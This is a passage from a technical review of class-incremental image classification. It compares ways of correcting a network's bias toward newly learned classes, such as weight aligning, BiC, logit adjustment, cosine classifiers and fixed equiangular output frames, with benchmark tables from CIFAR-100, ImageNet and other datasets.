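| Class averages only | 53.5 | 47.6 | 42.2 |
| Both | 55.2 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| Both, only when a new class would win | 56.4 | 50.8 | 44.1 |

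With few exemplars, nearly all the gain comes from the class averages. With 5,000 exemplars, IL2M is not always the best method. A method that freezes the feature extractor after the first step and trains a separate classifier for each class reached 47.0% over ten steps. In a 20-step run, a nearest-mean classifier on the same fine-tuned network scored 46.2%, compared with 42.0% for IL2M.

Both of Belouadah and Popescu's methods omit distillation, which they found harmful on large datasets when exemplars are available. This seems to contradict the results of Zhao's group, whose largest gains needed distillation. In the last ImageNet step with 5,000 exemplars, a network fine-tuned without distillation assigned 5,507 of the 45,000 old-class test images to old classes, and 57% of those assignments were correct. With distillation, the network assigned 16,118 to old classes, but only 10% of those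 assignments were correct. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the share of correct assignments in Zhao's network from 66% to 73%.

Like Ahn's group, Belouadah and Popescu suggest that distillation passes on the previous network's preference for its newest classes, and most confusions among old classes did go to the most recent old group. Aligning after every step would correct the previous network before the next one learns from it, which may explain why distillation and aligning work well together. Belouadah and Popescu also conclude that distillation is useful only for small datasets, which fits the gain that Zhao's group measured on CIFAR-100. For *ScaIL*, they compared iCaRL with and without distillation, using ten steps and exemplars for 1% of the training images. Distillation raised average top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.4% to 83.7%, but lowered it by 12 to 13 points on each of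 the three larger datasets.

### Weight aligning in 2025 and 2026

*CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) compared weight aligning with newer methods under the same conditions, with a ResNet-18, three random seeds and ten classes per step. The methods with a memory stored 2,000 exemplars. The table shows last-step accuracy for networks that started from random weights.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CORe50 |
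|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.0 | 9.3 | 15.8 |
| iCaRL | 40.8 | 40.2 | 45.8 |
| Weight aligning | 51.9 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| FOSTER | 57.1 | 66.1 | 58.9 |
| MEMO | 58.5 | 60.9 | 56.2 |
| DER | 59.0 | 64.4 | 54.3 |

Weight aligning beats iCaRL by 6 to 15 points, but the three methods that enlarge the network as classes arrive all beat weight aligning on every dataset. The difference is largest on ImageNet-100 and smallest on CORe50. This fits the view that accuracy is lost in both the output layer and the features, since a network with more capacity can learn features for the new classes without overwriting the old ones.

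These figures are for complete methods, including distillation, so they do not show how much the aligning step contributes by itself. According to Ma and Zhu, several competing methods that enlarge the network also rescale logits or weights after training, so the comparison is partly between weight aligning and methods derived from it.

Small groups of new classes cause a separate problem, as Xu and colleagues found when they let the number of classes vary from step to step. If the norms in a group have a standard deviation of σ, the mean over C new classes varies by about σ/√C. This hardly matters with 20 classes, but with one class the mean is just that class's norm. In an invented example with a mean old norm of 1.0, a single new class with a norm of 2.0 gives γ = 0.5, and one with a norm of 1.2 gives γ = 0.83. Rescaling then reduces a new-class logit of 5.6 to 2.8 or 4.7, so whether it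 exceeds an old-class logit of 4.0 depends on that one norm.

Xu's group therefore align the weights only partly when few classes arrive. Their method, Dynamic Intervention Weight Alignment, uses a strength η that rises with the number of new classes and lies between 0, which leaves the new weights unchanged, and 1, which gives ordinary weight aligning.

*SPARS* objects more broadly that correcting outputs and weight norms may have limited effect because it compensates for the imbalance without removing its causes. The CIFAR-100 results partly support this. Aligning brought the network to 59.2%, and most of the remaining 11-point gap to joint training comes from features that rescaling cannot restore. Ma and Zhu add that the earliest classes still have low recall after aligning, and that the method cannot be applied to cosine classifiers, which ignore the length of the weight vectors.

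## How is a correction learned from held-out data?

Weight aligning sets the size of its correction from the weights, and IL2M sets it from stored averages. BiC ("bias correction"), a method from Wu's group, instead measures how strongly the trained network favours the new classes on held-out images and fits the correction to that. The "bias" in its name means recency bias.

### Two parameters per step

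In each step after the first, BiC works as follows:

1. Set aside a tenth of each old class's exemplars, and the same number of images from each new class.
2. Train the whole network on the remaining images, with cross-entropy and distillation.
3. Freeze the network. Leave the old-class logits alone and replace every new-class logit o with αo + β.
4. Choose the α and β that give the lowest cross-entropy loss on the images set aside.

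In the last step of the running example, BiC holds out two or three images per class, about 250 in all. That is too few to fit a separate correction for each of 100 classes, but it can be enough to fit two parameters that all new classes share.

Fitting α and β on the training images would not work. Wu's group train for 250 passes per step, so by step 5 the network may have trained on an exemplar from step 1 more than a thousand times. Lanzillotta's group found that after such long training, the exemplars' feature vectors cover a narrower region than those of the class as a whole. A stored bird picture then gets a high "bird" logit, while a new bird picture lies further out and may be classified as a monkey. The stored pictures would therefore show almost no bias from which to fit α and β.

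BiC does not train the network on the held-out exemplars in the current step, but the network probably trained on most of them when their class was new.

### Results, and the price in exemplars

Wu's group also tested BiC, which gained 16 points in the running example, on two much larger datasets, each in ten steps. They used ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 20,000 exemplars, and face photographs of 10,000 people from the MS-Celeb-1M collection, with 50,000 exemplars. The table gives accuracy in percent (top-5 for ImageNet).

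| Dataset and method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, iCaRL | 90.0 | 83.0 | 63.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet, End-to-End Incremental Learning | 95.0 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet, BiC | 94.1 | 92.5 | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Faces, iCaRL | 94.3 | 94.3 | 81.1 | 65.6 |
| Faces, BiC | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 88.0 |

BiC's lead grows as the number of exemplars per old class falls. On CIFAR-100 the three methods were close, and End-to-End Incremental Learning was slightly ahead when each step added only five or ten classes. Wu's group attribute the difference between datasets to the number of similar classes. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and when they arrive in different steps, a small shift of the boundary between two breeds misclassifies many images. It may also matter that the larger datasets leave more images for fitting α and β, about 2,000 from old classes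 on ImageNet compared with 200 on CIFAR-100.

These comparisons are between complete methods. Wu's group did not report ImageNet or face results for their network without the correction, and they read the competitors' ImageNet figures off published graphs. Only the CIFAR-100 experiment isolates the effect of α and β.

Every exemplar set aside is one that the network cannot learn from. Wu's group varied the share on CIFAR-100:

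| Exemplars for training : held out | 9:1 | 8:2 | 7:3 | 6:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step accuracy (%) | 56.7 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 51.2 |

Holding out each further tenth of the images lowers accuracy by almost two points on average, so holding out the first tenth may lower it by about as much. The table cannot show this directly, because without held-out images there is no correction to compare. It does show that a tenth is enough to fit the two parameters, since holding out more never helped. For the faces, Wu's group had to hold out a fifth, because each person had only five exemplars in the last step and a fifth of those is one photograph.

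### The correction that class counts imply

If the new classes' advantage came only from how common they are in training, one could calculate the correction without fitting anything. It follows from Bayes' rule, which also gave the odds of 20 to 1 in the worked example. The probability of class c is proportional to P(x | c) · P(c), where P(x | c) is how likely the class is to produce image x and P(c) is its share of the images. Suppose that the images within each class are distributed the same way in training and in the test, and only the shares differ. Then the right probabilities for the test are the training probabilities divided by each class's training share and multiplied by its test share. In terms of logits,

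o′_c = o_c − ln P_train(c) + ln P_test(c)

On a balanced test set, the last term is the same for every class and has no effect on the prediction, so the correction only subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit. Researchers on long-tailed data call this logit adjustment, and *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) credits it to Menon and colleagues and to Hong and colleagues. The general idea is older. Deng's group, whose one-number offset is a version of it, traces it to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues.

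In the last step of the running example, subtracting the logarithms raises new-class logits by 3.18 and old-class logits by 6.17, so the new classes drop by 3.0 relative to the old ones. This is the same as BiC with α = 1 and β = −3.0. With a fixed memory, the old classes lose exemplars at each step, so the offset grows from 1.6 in the second step to 2.3, 2.7 and 3.0 in the next three.

The formula is accurate only if its two assumptions hold. One is that the network has learned the true probabilities for its training data. According to *Prior2Posterior* (2024), this is a strong assumption for a network of limited capacity, and estimating the shares from the network's own predictions is better. For example, if training stops before the gap between old and new classes has fully developed, subtracting 3.0 tilts the predictions towards the old classes. In practice, people often multiply the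 logarithm by an adjustable strength, but choosing that strength again requires held-out data.

The other assumption is that training and test images of a class come from the same distribution. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this fails for classes with few images, since test images of such a class stay widely scattered even when its training images do not. Without the assumption, the correction has an extra term:

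o′_c = o_c − ln P_train(c) − ln ζ_c

where ζ_c is the ratio of P(x | c) in training to P(x | c) in the test. A typical new bird picture lies outside the narrow region that the stored bird pictures cover, so its ζ is below 1 and "bird" needs to rise by more than the class counts imply. Counting images cannot reveal how much more. Held-out images can, at least on average, and this is the main argument for fitting the correction.

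### Should one add or multiply?

*A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) expresses several methods in the common form αo + β, where the log-frequency correction changes only β and weight aligning changes only α.

Multiplying the logits is the obvious way to correct for longer weight vectors. Hasegawa and Sato (2024), in *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment*, found a reason to multiply even when all the weight vectors have the same length. They fixed the output layer in advance, with unit-length weight vectors at equal angles to each other, and trained only the feature extractor. Rare classes still lost accuracy, because the features of their test images scattered more widely.

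The argument assumes neural collapse, so that all training images of a class have the same feature vector. Test images scatter around that vector, and the bound on their distance from it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training images. The boundary between two classes should therefore lie further from the rarer one. If the average feature vectors of the two classes are equally long, the best boundary divides the angle between the classes' weight vectors in the ratio of the square roots of the class sizes, with the larger part going to the rarer class.

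With the image counts of the running example, the weight vectors of an old and a new class would be 90.6° apart, and the boundary should lie 74° from the old class's vector. Dividing every logit by the square root of its class size puts the boundary at 77°, close to the 74° target. Subtracting the logarithm of the class size puts it at 57° for a feature vector of length 10 and at 51° for one of length 20. The angle is smaller for the longer vector because a fixed offset has less effect when the logits are large.

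Under Bayes' rule, that dependence on the feature vector's length is correct, because a longer vector produces larger differences between logits, and this stronger evidence should outweigh how common a class is. Under Hasegawa and Sato's theory it is a flaw, since the best boundary depends only on angles. Adding a correction to the logits is therefore right if only the class shares change and the logits are accurate log-probabilities, which in theory requires unlimited training data, while multiplying is right if the features have collapsed and the rare classes scatter more, or if the weight vectors are too long.

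Hasegawa and Sato compared multiplying with adding on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, and on Helena, a table of numerical data. Multiplying was as accurate as their theoretically best boundaries on every dataset. Adding was less accurate in some cases and about equal in others.

The best strength varied widely, however. When Hasegawa and Sato scaled each logit by n^(−γ), where n is the class size, the best γ was 0.71 for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 and 0.20 for ImageNet, compared with a theoretical value of 0.5. If new classes had 20 times as many training examples as old ones, a γ of 0.71 would multiply the new-class logits by 0.12 relative to the old-class logits, and a γ of 0.20 would multiply them by 0.55. Hasegawa and Sato link the low ImageNet value to incomplete training. The network classified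 only 87% of its training images correctly, and the scatter of features differs less between classes when the features have not collapsed. The paper chose γ on validation data, so this multiplicative correction also had to be fitted.

Class-incremental learning meets neither set of assumptions exactly. The narrow exemplars and the longer weight vectors of the new classes favour multiplying, but the class counts also create a constant gap, which favours adding. Neither theory includes feature drift. BiC avoids the choice by fitting both parameters. Wu's group did not test α or β alone, so their results do not show which contributes more to the correction.

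### Retraining on balanced data

Balanced fine-tuning uses the stored images differently. Instead of fitting a correction to a frozen network, it trains the network a little longer on equal numbers of images per class. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* adds this as a separate stage after the main training of each step:

1. Keep all exemplars of the old classes, and cut each new class down to the same number of images, choosing those that best represent the class average.
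2. Train the whole network on this smaller set for 30 passes, starting at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate at the start of the main training.
3. During this stage, add a temporary distillation loss on the new classes' outputs, so that the network does not forget what it has just learned from the images now left out.

In the last step of the running example, this set would have 25 images for each of 100 classes, or 2,500 of the 12,000 available. Each new class would temporarily lose 475 of its 500 images, which is why the new classes need the extra distillation.

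The method's effect is clearest when comparing two networks, both trained with heavy data augmentation (random changes to brightness, contrast and cropping). The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-100, excluding the first step.

| Classes per step | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without balanced fine-tuning (%) | 59.2 | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| With balanced fine-tuning (%) | 63.8 | 64.0 | 63.2 |

The gain is between 4.6 and 6.1 points. Hou and colleagues also end each step by fine-tuning on a balanced set of exemplars from all classes, but this had only a small effect on CIFAR-100 because their cosine classifier and two additional losses had already corrected most of the imbalance.

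The main risk of balanced fine-tuning is overfitting, as Masana and colleagues note, because the few exemplars may not represent their classes well. It also reuses images that the network has already fitted closely, so the problem of narrow exemplars remains. A ResNet-32 has nearly half a million parameters to adjust on those 2,500 images, including 6,500 in the output layer, whereas BiC has only two. However, balanced fine-tuning can change the features and the directions of the weight vectors, which BiC leaves as they are, and it does not need to withhold any exemplars from the main training.

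### Learned or fixed, with a small memory or none

The methods differ most in what they need once training has finished.

| Correction | Fitted parameters | Data it needs | Without exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 2 per step | Held-out images of old and new classes | Impossible |
| Balanced fine-tuning | The whole network | Equal numbers of images per class | Same as plain fine-tuning |
| Log-frequency offset | None, or one strength | Number of training images per class | Undefined |
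| Weight aligning | None | The weights alone | Possible |

The log-frequency offset fails without exemplars because the old classes then have a training share of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula would give every old class an unlimited advantage.

BiC performs poorly with a small memory, and *A Comprehensive Study* finds that it works only when its held-out set is large enough. This is consistent with its collapse in the 50-step test with 250 exemplars. Most old classes in the late steps had only two to five exemplars each, so setting one aside removed a large part of the data the network could learn from. Very small steps are also a problem. Masana and colleagues left steps with a single new class out of their comparison, partly because they could not apply BiC to them directly.

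A recent test suggests that BiC does not outperform iCaRL on every kind of data. *EndoCIL* (2025) compared the last-step accuracy of several methods on four sets of images from inside the digestive tract, with 30 exemplars per class.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | iCaRL | BiC | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Kvasir | 35 | 74 | 72 | 88 |
| Gastrovision | 30 | 56 | 56 | 72 |
| Kvasir-Capsule | 44 | 74 | 74 | 99 |
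| Capsule Vision | 20 | 45 | 48 | 78 |

BiC and iCaRL's nearest-mean classifier are within three points of each other in every case, and both fall well short of joint training. Correcting the output layer therefore worked about as well as not using it. Part of the reason may be that medical image collections are often uneven across classes, and a single α and β cannot correct an imbalance among the new classes.

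In their 2026 experiments, Deng and colleagues avoided the shortage of exemplars by setting aside 500 additional training images to fit their offset. Their replay memory held no more than 500 images, so a real learner with the same total storage would have had to reserve half of it for fitting the offset.

Privacy rules may forbid storing any images. For this case, Slim, Belouadah and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory*, learn the correction on other datasets. They run the same training sequence, without replay, on reference datasets for which they have all the images. After each step, they fit the correction on stored validation images of all classes so far, average the parameters over the reference datasets, and apply the averages at the same step on the dataset of interest.

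They also replace BiC's single pair with a separate α and β for every group of classes, including the old ones, because the network forgets some old groups more than others. This requires very little storage, with 108 numbers for a sequence of ten steps and 418 for twenty.

The approach depends on datasets needing similar values of α and β when they are learned in the same number of steps. Slim and colleagues tested this with four training methods and four target datasets that differed from the reference data to varying degrees, and accuracy improved in almost every configuration. They expected the correction to suit the method of Hou and colleagues better than plain distillation. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, average logits under Hou's method rose fairly steadily from the oldest group of classes to the newest, whereas under distillation they followed no clear order and varied more within each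 group. The correction uses one α and one β per group, so it can remove a steady trend between groups but not the variation within them.

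## What happens if the weights are normalised during training?

Weight aligning and BiC remove the new classes' advantage after it has developed. Normalising the weights during training instead keeps the output layer's weight vectors the same length throughout. This closes the gap in norms and bias terms between old and new classes, but most of the training images still come from the new classes, so part of the imbalance can move into the directions of the weight vectors and into the features.

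### The cosine classifier

The best-known layer of this kind is the cosine classifier, which Hou and colleagues were the first to use in class-incremental learning. They divide the weight vector and the feature vector by their lengths, drop the bias term, and compute

p_c(x) = exp(η cos θ_c) / Σ_j exp(η cos θ_j)

where θ_c is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class c. The scale η is a single number that all classes share and that the network learns along with its other parameters. The class at the smallest angle wins, however long its weight vector is.

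The scale η multiplies every logit equally, so it doesn't change which class is predicted. Softmax needs it to produce confident probabilities, because cosines lie only between −1 and 1. Suppose 100 weight vectors are spread at equal angles and an image's feature vector points in exactly the same direction as its class's weight vector. The correct class gets a probability of only 2.7% with η = 1, but 61% with η = 5 and 99.6% with η = 10. Without a scale, the loss would stay high even for perfectly aligned images, and they would produce almost as large a gradient at the logits as misclassified ones.

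Hou et al. also remove the ReLU after the last layer of the feature extractor, so that features can be negative. If all entries were zero or positive, no two feature vectors could be more than 90° apart, and all the classes would lie in one orthant of the feature space.

With the lengths out of the formula, an update can only turn a weight vector. Each image turns the vector of its own class towards its features and the other vectors away. The new classes' vectors are still turned towards image features most often, and the network can still lower its cross-entropy loss by learning how common the new classes are. In the running example, learning this means adding a logit gap of ln 20, or about 3.0, in favour of a new class on an ambiguous image. At η = 10, a difference of 0.3 between two cosines produces the same gap.

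### What the companion losses add

Hou's full method has two further parts. The first freezes the old classes' weight vectors and uses the loss 1 − cos(old features, new features) to penalise any change in the direction of an image's feature vector since the previous step. The second requires an exemplar's cosine with its own class to exceed its cosine with each of the two highest-scoring new classes by at least 0.5.

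Hou's group ran an ablation on CIFAR-100, training on 50 classes first and then adding ten classes in each of five steps. They added the parts of their method one at a time, and accuracy rose each time. Their simplest variant already combined the cosine classifier with a distillation loss on the cosines, so the ablation does not show the effect of normalisation alone.

The test that adds 50 new classes in a single step, with 20 exemplars per old class, is more informative because Hou's group classified the same test images in two ways. The table gives the percentage accuracy on all 100 classes.

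| Method | Output layer | Nearest-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 51.80 | 59.13 |
| Hou's full method | 62.34 | 60.21 |

The nearest-mean results differ by only 1.1 points, so by this measure the two networks had similarly good features, but the output-layer results differ by 10.5 points. In iCaRL's network, the output layer scored 7.3 points below the nearest-mean rule on the same features, whereas in Hou's network it scored 2.1 points above. The full method thus seems to have repaired most of the damage in the output layer, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the cosine classifier from that of the other parts.

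### Normalising during training or rescaling afterwards

Normalisation helped much less in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. They repeated the running example with cross-entropy and distillation, but kept every weight vector at length one throughout training. Accuracy over the five steps was 83.1%, 72.3%, 61.6%, 53.1% and 46.0%. Compared with the same training without normalisation, this was slightly worse at the second step and 3.1 points better at the last. Weight aligning, applied after ordinary training, gained 16.3 points at the last step and reached 59.2%.

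Zhao's group think that the imbalance moves to the feature extractor, which has to adapt more to the many new images if the output layer cannot adapt by lengthening its weight vectors. Damage to the feature extractor is harder to undo, because all classes share it, whereas each weight vector belongs to one class. This explanation is plausible, but Zhao's group did not test it. Retraining the output layer of the normalised network on all the data, as Wu's group did with their own network, would have shown whether its features were worse.

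The two findings are compatible. Both groups found that a normalised layer does better than an uncorrected one, but only Zhao's group compared it with a correction made after training. The layers also differ, since Zhao's group normalised the weights but not the features. To protect what the network had learned, Zhao's group relied on distillation over the old classes' outputs, while Hou's group restricted how far the feature vectors could turn. Hou's restriction protects the features, where Zhao's group expect the damage.

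The number of classes learned first also matters. Hou's group began with half of all classes and Zhao's group with a fifth. In *Class-incremental Learning with Rectified Feature-Graph Preservation*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran Hou's full method from a large start (50 classes, then five steps of ten) and a small one (ten steps of ten). The table gives last-step accuracy in percent with 2,000 exemplars.

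| Method | CIFAR-100, ten steps of ten | CIFAR-100, 50 first | ImageNet-100, ten steps of ten | ImageNet-100, 50 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 43.1 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| BiC | 44.0 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| Hou's full method | 39.9 | 54.5 | 34.4 | 60.1 |

After a large first step, Hou's method performs as well as the others or slightly better. After a first step of ten classes it does worse, by 21 points on ImageNet-100. Lei and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a well-trained feature extractor. This is consistent with Kim and Han's finding that Hou's method keeps its features stable but learns almost nothing useful from later classes. The weakness may therefore come from the losses used alongside the cosine classifier, not from the classifier itself. The 62.34% in Hou's test depends on a large first step.

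*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) shows how a preference for new classes can survive in the angles alone. The new classes have real photographs, while an image generator supplies the replayed images of the old classes. Suppose that a feature vector is the sum of a part s, which separates new from old classes, and a part d, which separates real from synthetic images. Training images of the new class then lie at s + d and those of the old class at −s − d. Each class's weight vector has length one and points in the direction of that class's training images. A real test image of the old class lies at −s + d. Its product with the new class's weight vector is proportional to ‖d‖² − ‖s‖², so the network classifies it as new whenever the real–synthetic difference is larger than the difference between the classes.

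### Different layers on frozen features

If the feature extractor is frozen, the imbalance cannot move into it. Lesort and colleagues compared output layers under this condition, on features from pretrained networks. They trained without replay on three streams of new classes: CIFAR-10 in five steps, the 50 objects of CORe50 in ten steps, and 200 bird species in ten steps. Each layer went through eight different task orders. The layers compute these logits:

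| Layer | Logit of class c |
|---|---|
| Linear | ‖w_c‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_c + b_c |
| Linear without bias term | ‖w_c‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_c |
| WeightNorm | ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_c |
| Cosine | cos θ_c |

WeightNorm and the cosine layer usually did best on these streams, while removing only the bias term made no difference. Lesort's group take this as a reason to doubt that correcting bias terms reduces forgetting, though they suspect that the answer depends on the task. They understand BiC to work by correcting bias terms, but it also rescales the logits. Removing the bias term might change nothing because, when features are never negative, a weight vector can raise or lower its class's logit on every image, as a bias term would.

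Lesort's group also tested an older form of weight normalisation, in which each class learns its own scaling factor and bias term. The imbalance could return through those scaling factors. Lesort's group say Zhao's experiment used this type of layer, but Zhao's group describe one in which every weight vector has unit norm, so the scaling factors probably do not explain their 46.0%.

The cosine layer also did badly when Lesort's group trained on all of CORe50 at once, in shuffled order. It reached 53.9%, against 76.3% for the linear layer. Shuffled data contain no old or new classes, so recency bias cannot be the reason. The results at three learning rates suggest that the cosine layer trained slowly.

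| Layer | Learning rate 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 76.6 | 76.3 | 62.6 |
| WeightNorm | 77.0 | 73.0 | 30.6 |
| Cosine | 53.9 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

At the lowest learning rate, the cosine layer is hardly better than guessing among 50 objects, which would give 2%. At the highest, it may still have been improving when training stopped. Lesort's cosine layer has no scale η. With 50 classes at equal angles, it therefore gives even a perfectly placed image a probability of only 5.4% for its own class, so training cannot concentrate on the images that the layer still gets wrong. The gradients are also small. WeightNorm, which matched the linear layer, differs from the cosine layer only in the factor ‖φ(x)‖, which multiplies its logits and gradients. The 53.9% therefore mostly reflects the missing scale and is weak evidence about Hou's classifier, which learns a scale.

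Slow training may have helped the cosine layer on the streams, because small updates change the old classes' weights less. WeightNorm is better evidence for normalisation, since it did well on the streams and learned at a normal speed on shuffled data.

### A bias term inside the normalisation

Lei's group put a bias term back in a form that cannot grow without limit. Their rectified cosine normalisation appends a learnable number b_c to each weight vector and the constant 1 to each feature vector, and then normalises both:

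score of class c = cosine of the angle between (w_c, b_c) and (φ(x), 1)

When cosine normalisation is combined with binary cross-entropy, each class becomes a separate yes-or-no decision. The loss is low only if an image's feature vector lies more than 90° from the weight vectors of all the wrong classes, and two dimensions have room for only four such directions. In a simulation with more than four classes, the feature vectors of different classes collapsed onto a few shared directions under ordinary cosine normalisation, but the rectified version kept them apart. In the rectified version, a negative bias b_c lowers the score of every image a little, so smaller angles are enough. If w_c and φ(x) both have length 1 and b_c = −0.5, the score is negative for any angle above 60°, which makes room for six classes.

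Crowding of this kind probably does not matter much at normal size. In the 64-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-32, up to 128 vectors can be at least 90° apart, and CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes. The rectified version still helped on CIFAR-100, where it started level with ordinary cosine normalisation and gradually outperformed it as classes were added.

Another experiment by Lei's group supports the idea that the imbalance can move into the features. When they replaced binary cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy and kept the normalisation, accuracy tilted towards the classes of the last step. They classify test images with the nearest-mean rule, not the output layer, so the tilt must come from the features or from the exemplars that represent each class.

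### Output layers fixed in advance

A cosine classifier equalises the lengths of the weight vectors, but training still determines their directions. *Neural Collapse Terminus* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) fixes the directions as well. Before training starts, it assigns a unit vector to each of the K classes that will ever arrive, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between every pair. This arrangement, a simplex equiangular tight frame, is the pattern that weight vectors form in neural collapse. The output layer stays fixed while training changes only the features.

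Two losses do this. One pulls each image's normalised feature vector towards the vector e_y of its class, and the other is a distillation loss of the same form on the features:

½(e_y·φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − 1)²

Other classes do not appear in this loss, so new images no longer push old classes down in the output layer. New images still make up most of each batch, though, and could change the shared feature extractor. At the start of a step, the features of new classes lie far from their assigned vectors, so they would dominate the loss. Yang and colleagues therefore start each new class's vector at the average of its current features and move it to the assigned position in equal stages over the step.

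The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, averaged over all steps including the first. The first step has 50 classes, the other 50 are split over 5, 10 or 25 further steps, and 20 exemplars are kept per class.

| Output layer | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou's full method | 70.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Equal angles, with Hou's classification and distillation losses | 77.3 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
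| Equal angles, new losses, no gradual move | 78.2 | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| Equal angles, new losses, gradual move | 79.3 | 77.6 | 75.0 |
| Right angles, new losses, gradual move | 78.0 | 76.1 | 73.3 |
| Class averages, never moved to fixed positions | 62.7 | 56.2 | 57.0 |

The fixed positions account for most of the gain. Combined with Hou's classification and distillation losses, they score 6 to 9 points higher than Hou's full method. The exact angle matters less, since placing the vectors at right angles lowers the score by only one to two points.

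On the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, learned in equal steps, the lead over Hou's method was smaller, at 1.8 points with 10 steps and 4.8 points with 20. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 from Liu and colleagues, with the largest classes first and five further steps, Yang's group reached 56.7%, against 45.9% for the method of Liu's group and 42.7% for Hou's. This benchmark is a good test of a fixed layer because the class sizes differ within steps as well as between them.

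Yang's group also proved that in the unconstrained features model, every training image ends up exactly on its class's vector, whatever the class counts or order of arrival. The theorem does not cover test images, so it does not guarantee where the network will place those of a class with only 20 exemplars.

### When the number of classes is unknown

The frame must have a vector for every class that will arrive, but in practice that number is seldom known in advance. Yang's group suggest preparing many more vectors than needed. On ImageNet-100, using a frame for 1,000 classes instead of 100 lowered average accuracy by at most one point. *Fresh-CL* (2025) avoids guessing the number of classes by using as many vectors as there are feature dimensions.

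Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, found that accuracy falls as the prepared frame gets larger, and argue that its vectors end up very close together. However, the angle between two vectors never drops below 90°. It is 96.4° in a frame for 10 classes, 90.6° in one for 100 and 90.06° in one for 1,000. An oversized frame does reduce separation a lot when there are very few classes, since two classes could otherwise be 180° apart and five classes 104.5°. From ten classes upwards, it reduces the angle by at most about 6°. Their stronger objection is that a frame with random directions may fit badly with the features the network would learn by itself.

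Their method, ProNC, therefore builds the frame from the network. After ordinary training on the first step, it finds the equal-angle frame closest to the average feature vectors of the classes. Before each later step, it adds new directions at right angles to the ones already in use and recomputes a frame for all the classes so far. The old vectors have to turn slightly to make room. When a frame grows from K to K′ classes, the cosine between a vector's old and new positions works out as

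√[(K − 1)K′ / (K(K′ − 1))]

Each old vector rotates by about 13° when the number of classes grows from 10 to 20, and by about 2° when it grows from 90 to 100. A distillation loss on the features limits the forgetting this rotation causes. Wang and colleagues report clear gains over replay methods and over a fixed frame on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with 200 or 500 exemplars.

In *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combine a growing frame with a growing network. They train the main part of the network on about half the classes in the first step, then freeze it and add a small module for each later step. Each module receives the previous module's output and, directly, the frozen part's features. This kept the modules' features more alike than a simple chain did, scoring 0.85 rather than 0.52 on a similarity measure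 with a maximum of 1.

### Does the frame help by itself?

*An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026) tests the equal-angle frame in a setting where only the output layer learns. The features come from a frozen pretrained network, and the output layer is fitted by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Normally, the target for an image is a list with 1 for its class and 0 for all others. Replacing these targets with the vectors of the frame changes nothing.

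The reason takes one line of algebra. The fit is linear in its targets, so if ordinary regression gives an image the scores s_1, …, s_K, regression on the frame predicts the vector Σ_j s_j e_j. Its product with the vector of class k is

(K s_k − Σ_j s_j) / (K − 1)

The sum is the same for every class, so the classifier still predicts the class with the highest s_k. Expanding the frame step by step was harmful because the fit kept old targets that no longer matched the current frame. The result applies to regression on frozen features, not to cross-entropy, but it suggests that the gains of Yang's group come from how a fixed target shapes the feature extractor during training, since equal angles have no effect once the features are fixed.

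Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, looked at what goes wrong in networks trained with ProNC. Their output layers have equal norms and equal angles and no bias terms, so the layout favours no step's classes. Larue splits accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = P(correct step) × P(correct class, given the correct step)

The first factor is the share of images that the network assigns to any class from the right step. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps with 200 exemplars, this share was 42.81% on the test images after the last step, although the network could still distinguish well between classes within a step. The other 57.19% went to classes from the wrong step. This figure includes images assigned to older steps as well as newer ones, so it does not measure recency bias alone. But equal norms did not make the scores of different steps comparable.

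The network assigned nearly all of the stored exemplars to the right step, so the problem could not be detected from them. With about two exemplars per old class, training can fit each one closely while the rest of the class drifts. The theorem of Yang's group does not rule out this gap between training and test images. Because of the gap, fitting a correction on the exemplars would not work, as Wu's group had found for BiC.

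Larue's correction leaves the network unchanged and adds distance-based evidence to each class score. It estimates where the average feature vector of each old class has moved, using a linear map from the previous network's features to the current ones, and measures how widely the class's exemplars scatter around that point. An image then scores higher for a class if it lies within the class's usual distance from the point. The correction gave the best last-step accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and memory size, and raised accuracy by up to 8.0 points over the uncorrected network. Because the scatter is measured on exemplars, which lie closer to their class's vector than test images do, the method probably underestimates how far the old classes have spread.

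## Can a different loss keep the imbalance from forming?

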